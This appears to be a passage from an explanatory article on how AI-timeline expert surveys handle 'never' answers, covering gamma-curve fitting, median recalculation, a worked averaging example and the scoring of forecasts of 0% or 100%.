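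Dreksler and colleagues asked for the probability that the event would never happen, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that it would happen before 2100, so neither group had to convert the word "never" into a probability.

### Why a gamma curve cannot hold *p*

To get a probability for every year, AI Impacts' analysts fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and then average the curves. For each person, they choose the curve with the smallest squared errors (least squares). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, describes the method.

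A gamma distribution describes a waiting time that is always finite. Its cumulative curve can rise quickly or slowly, but it always approaches 100%, so *p*, the probability that the event never happens, is 0 whatever the expert believes.

In an invented example, an engineer answers 19 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 60 years for 50%, and "never" for 90%. Her probability of HLMI over time therefore levels off somewhere between 50% and 90%. The analysts replace "never" with 100,000,000 years and fit a gamma curve to her three points.

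A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale. It can pass exactly through her first two points if the shape is 2 and the scale is about 36 years. The curve is then:

F(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/36) × e^(−*t*/36)

where *t* is the number of years from the survey. After 100 million years it stands at practically 100%, while her answer for that date was 90%. The squared error is 0.1², or 0.01, which is small. Any gamma curve flat enough to stay near 90% for that long would be badly wrong at 19 or 60 years, so the method settles for the error of 0.01.

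The fitted curve reaches 90% after about 139 years and 99% after about 237, even though the engineer had answered that the probability would never reach 90%.

If the analysts had replaced her "never" with 1,000 years or a trillion, they would have got the same curve, because it is already at almost 100% after 1,000 years. This is one reason the 2023 results barely depended on the number chosen. The other is that very few people typed "never". Choosing 100,000,000 over another large number therefore made little difference, but the method may still have misrepresented what those people meant.

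When someone types "never" for all three probabilities, all three points lie at 100 million years. An ordinary gamma curve through the middle of them stays near zero for the next few centuries, which is close to what the person meant. The method mainly fails to preserve the answers of people who type "never" only beside 90%. All of the four or so "never" answers about HLMI in 2023 seem to have been of this kind.

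Adamczewski found the same weakness in answers that didn't involve "never". When a gamma curve couldn't match all three points, it often matched two and missed the third, which was always the one at 10% or 90%. In one case, the expert had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

He recommended measuring error with log loss instead, which heavily penalises a curve for turning 90% into almost 100%. With log loss, the analysts could not have ignored the engineer's third point, and their choice of 100,000,000 would have mattered for her curve. He also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither change affected the group average much, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

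An analyst who wants a curve that levels off can use:

F(*t*) = (1 − *p*) × G(*t*)

where G(*t*) is a gamma curve, or any other that rises to 100%. But the engineer's three answers aren't enough to find *p*. If it is 15%, G has to pass through 12% at 19 years and 59% at 60 years. If it is 30%, G has to pass through 14% and 71%. Gamma curves can do both, and in both cases her overall probability never reaches 90%. Only another question, asking her for *p* itself, would settle it.

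The fixed-years format has the same problem even when nobody types "never". If an expert who gives HLMI only a 5% chance of ever existing enters three low percentages, the fitted gamma curve still climbs to 100% in the distant future, so the expert's doubt that HLMI will ever exist can look like a prediction that it will arrive late. With the method used in the original analysis, Adamczewski found that the average curve for full automation of labour passed 50% in 2110 but did not reach 80% until 2843. Part of that 733-year gap probably comes from respondents who thought full automation would never happen, but the curve can't show how much.

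### Putting the 28 back

An analyst who only wants a median doesn't need to give "never" a number. They can place it after every date, just as one can find the middle runner in a race without finishing times for those who dropped out.

At the 90% level, 142 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 responses were dates and 28 were "never". Their published median of 2075 is the median of the 142 dates. If we rank the 28 "never" responses after every date, the median of all 170 falls between the 85th and 86th responses. Both are dates, at about the 60th percentile of the dated answers (85.5 / 142), so the new median cannot be earlier than 2075 and is probably later.

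The other medians would barely change. Adding back the seven "never" answers at 50% would put that median between the 52nd and 53rd percentiles of the dated answers, and adding back the two at 10% would put that median at the 51st. This again assumes that nobody left the question blank.

An analyst can include the 28 "never" answers in the median without assuming that anyone was certain, because a literal "never" at 90% belongs after every date. That placement is wrong for people who were protesting or had no estimate. If half of the 28 were such people and the analyst left them out, the median would move to about the 55th percentile.

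Müller and Bostrom could have published medians both with and without the "never" answers. The median without them, 2075, is the typical date among experts who thought the probability of HLMI would ever reach 90%. A reader who sees only that median might think the typical expert surveyed gave HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by 2075.

### A worked example

A median date doesn't show how much probability the group puts on never. That takes an average of *p*, and the average depends heavily on how the analyst treats "never". (The estimate of 4% to 18% for Müller and Bostrom's respondents was possible only because their boxes stood under stated percentages.)

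Suppose a survey asks 100 experts for the probability that a milestone will never be reached. Eighty of them give numbers, which average 5%. The other 20 write the word "never". The organisers ask those 20 what they meant and find that five were giving a considered forecast, with an average probability *p* of 95% that the milestone will never be reached. The other 15 were protesting, rejected the concept or had no estimate.

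| Treatment | Calculation | Average *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Count all 20 as certain | (80 × 5 + 20 × 100) / 100 | 24% |
| Drop all 20 | (80 × 5) / 80 | 5% |
| Keep only the five considered answers | (80 × 5 + 5 × 95) / 85 | 10.3% |
| Keep everyone, with the other 15 at 0% | (80 × 5 + 5 × 95 + 15 × 0) / 100 | 8.75% |
| Keep everyone, with the other 15 at 100% | (80 × 5 + 5 × 95 + 15 × 100) / 100 | 23.75% |

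The last two rows show the lowest and highest possible averages, given what the organisers found out. The two simplest treatments both fall outside that range. Dropping all 20 gives 5%, which is too low even if the other 15 were sure the milestone would arrive. Counting all 20 as certain gives 24%, which is slightly too high even if the other 15 were sure it wouldn't, because the five with considered views weren't completely certain.

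The figure of 10.3% is inside the range, but it is right for the whole group only if the 15 people left out have the same average *p* as the other 85. Protesters might be more or less sceptical than the rest.

The range is 15 points wide because *p* is unknown for 15% of the experts. Each additional 1% of respondents whose meaning the organisers can't establish widens the range by one point. Asking better follow-up questions would narrow it, but inviting more experts would not if the same share of them answered "never" without explaining why.

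Suppose six of the 15 have no estimate. The organisers can reasonably leave them out and report an average for the 94 people who have a view. They can ask the other nine again, giving those who rejected the concept a precise list of jobs and assuring the protesters that their complaint has been recorded. If the nine give an average *p* of 20%, the group's average is 11.2% ((80 × 5 + 5 × 95 + 9 × 20) / 94). The organisers should say that, for those who rejected the concept, this figure uses answers about the list and not the original milestone.

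How the analyst treats "never" answers also affects the dates. The group's average curve levels off at 100% minus the average *p*, so it passes 90% only if the average *p* is below 10%. An average of 5% therefore gives a 90% date, while averages of 10.3% and 24% give none. A headline such as "experts 90% sure of HLMI by 2120" could depend entirely on how the analyst treated 20 answers.

### The price of certainty

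In the example, the five experts with considered views assign "never" a probability of 95% rather than 100%. This difference barely changes the average, but it matters a great deal to anyone who later scores their forecasts.

The logarithmic rule, a common way of scoring forecasts, gives a penalty of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Scoring requires a deadline, so the table shows forecasts that an event will happen by a particular date.

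| Forecast | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 0% | Unlimited | 0 |

Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who says 0% instead of 1% gains about 0.01 points if the event doesn't happen. Over a thousand such events, that adds up to about ten points, but if even one of them happened, the penalty would be infinite and no later success could make up for it.

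AI has since met some of the milestones in these surveys. In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Grace and colleagues asked experts when AI would be able to write a high-school history essay, such as one on how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution, that would earn high marks and pass plagiarism detectors. Language models now write such essays routinely. Plagiarism detectors look for text copied from existing sources, so an original essay passes. The milestone doesn't require the essay to get past software that detects AI writing, which is a harder test.

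A respondent in 2022 might have typed "never" beside 10%, 50% and 90% for this milestone. If an analyst counts that as *p* = 100%, the forecast for every deadline is 0% and the penalty is unlimited. But the respondent only stated that the probability would never reach 10%. Someone who believed there was a 5% chance would have given the same three answers, and their penalty would be 3.0, so the unlimited penalty comes from the analyst's choice of 100%.

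An AI achievement that seems to refute an answer of "never" may also fall short of the milestone's exact wording. One milestone in the same survey was to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they had played. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but according to the survey's notes it had probably played a hundred million games against itself, compared with about 50,000 for Lee. Its victory therefore doesn't refute someone who answered "never". In 2023, the survey also included the milestone of solving a long-standing mathematical problem "without more input from humans". If a mathematician guides an AI system to a proof, a sceptic could fairly say that the condition hasn't been met.

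Other scoring rules penalize a wrong forecast of 0% less. If the penalty is the square of the error, a forecast of 0% receives a penalty of 1.00 when the event happens, barely more than the 0.98 for a forecast of 1%. The logarithmic rule is harsher because 0% counts as a claim that the event is impossible. Sometimes that claim is justified. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. An expert can safely answer "never" to a milestone that requires such a program, but nobody has a comparable proof about HLMI.

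Gruetzemacher and colleagues call any forecast of 0% or 100% "fundamentally flawed" unless the forecaster has inside information. They asked 157 experts about four near-term events, such as the arrival of highly automated cars, and 41 (26%) gave at least one answer of 0% or 100%. Many of them were probably rounding. If so, an analyst who takes every such answer literally will greatly overstate the experts' certainty.

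A single answer of 0% can also reduce a whole group's forecast to 0%. Some forecasters combine probabilities with the geometric mean of odds, which converts each of n probabilities to odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root. If 99 experts give a 50% chance and one gives 1%, the group's forecast is 48.9%. If that one expert gives 0% instead, the product is zero, and so is the forecast. Adamczewski could not use this method on the AI Impacts data, partly because many respondents entered 0% or 100%.

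An ordinary average is much less sensitive. In the worked example, changing the five considered answers from 95% to 99% would raise the group's average *p* by only 0.2 points. An analyst who can't ask a firm disbeliever exactly how sure they are can therefore enter something like 95% or 99%. The average will be almost the same as with 100%, and the disbeliever won't risk an unlimited penalty for a claim they may never have made.
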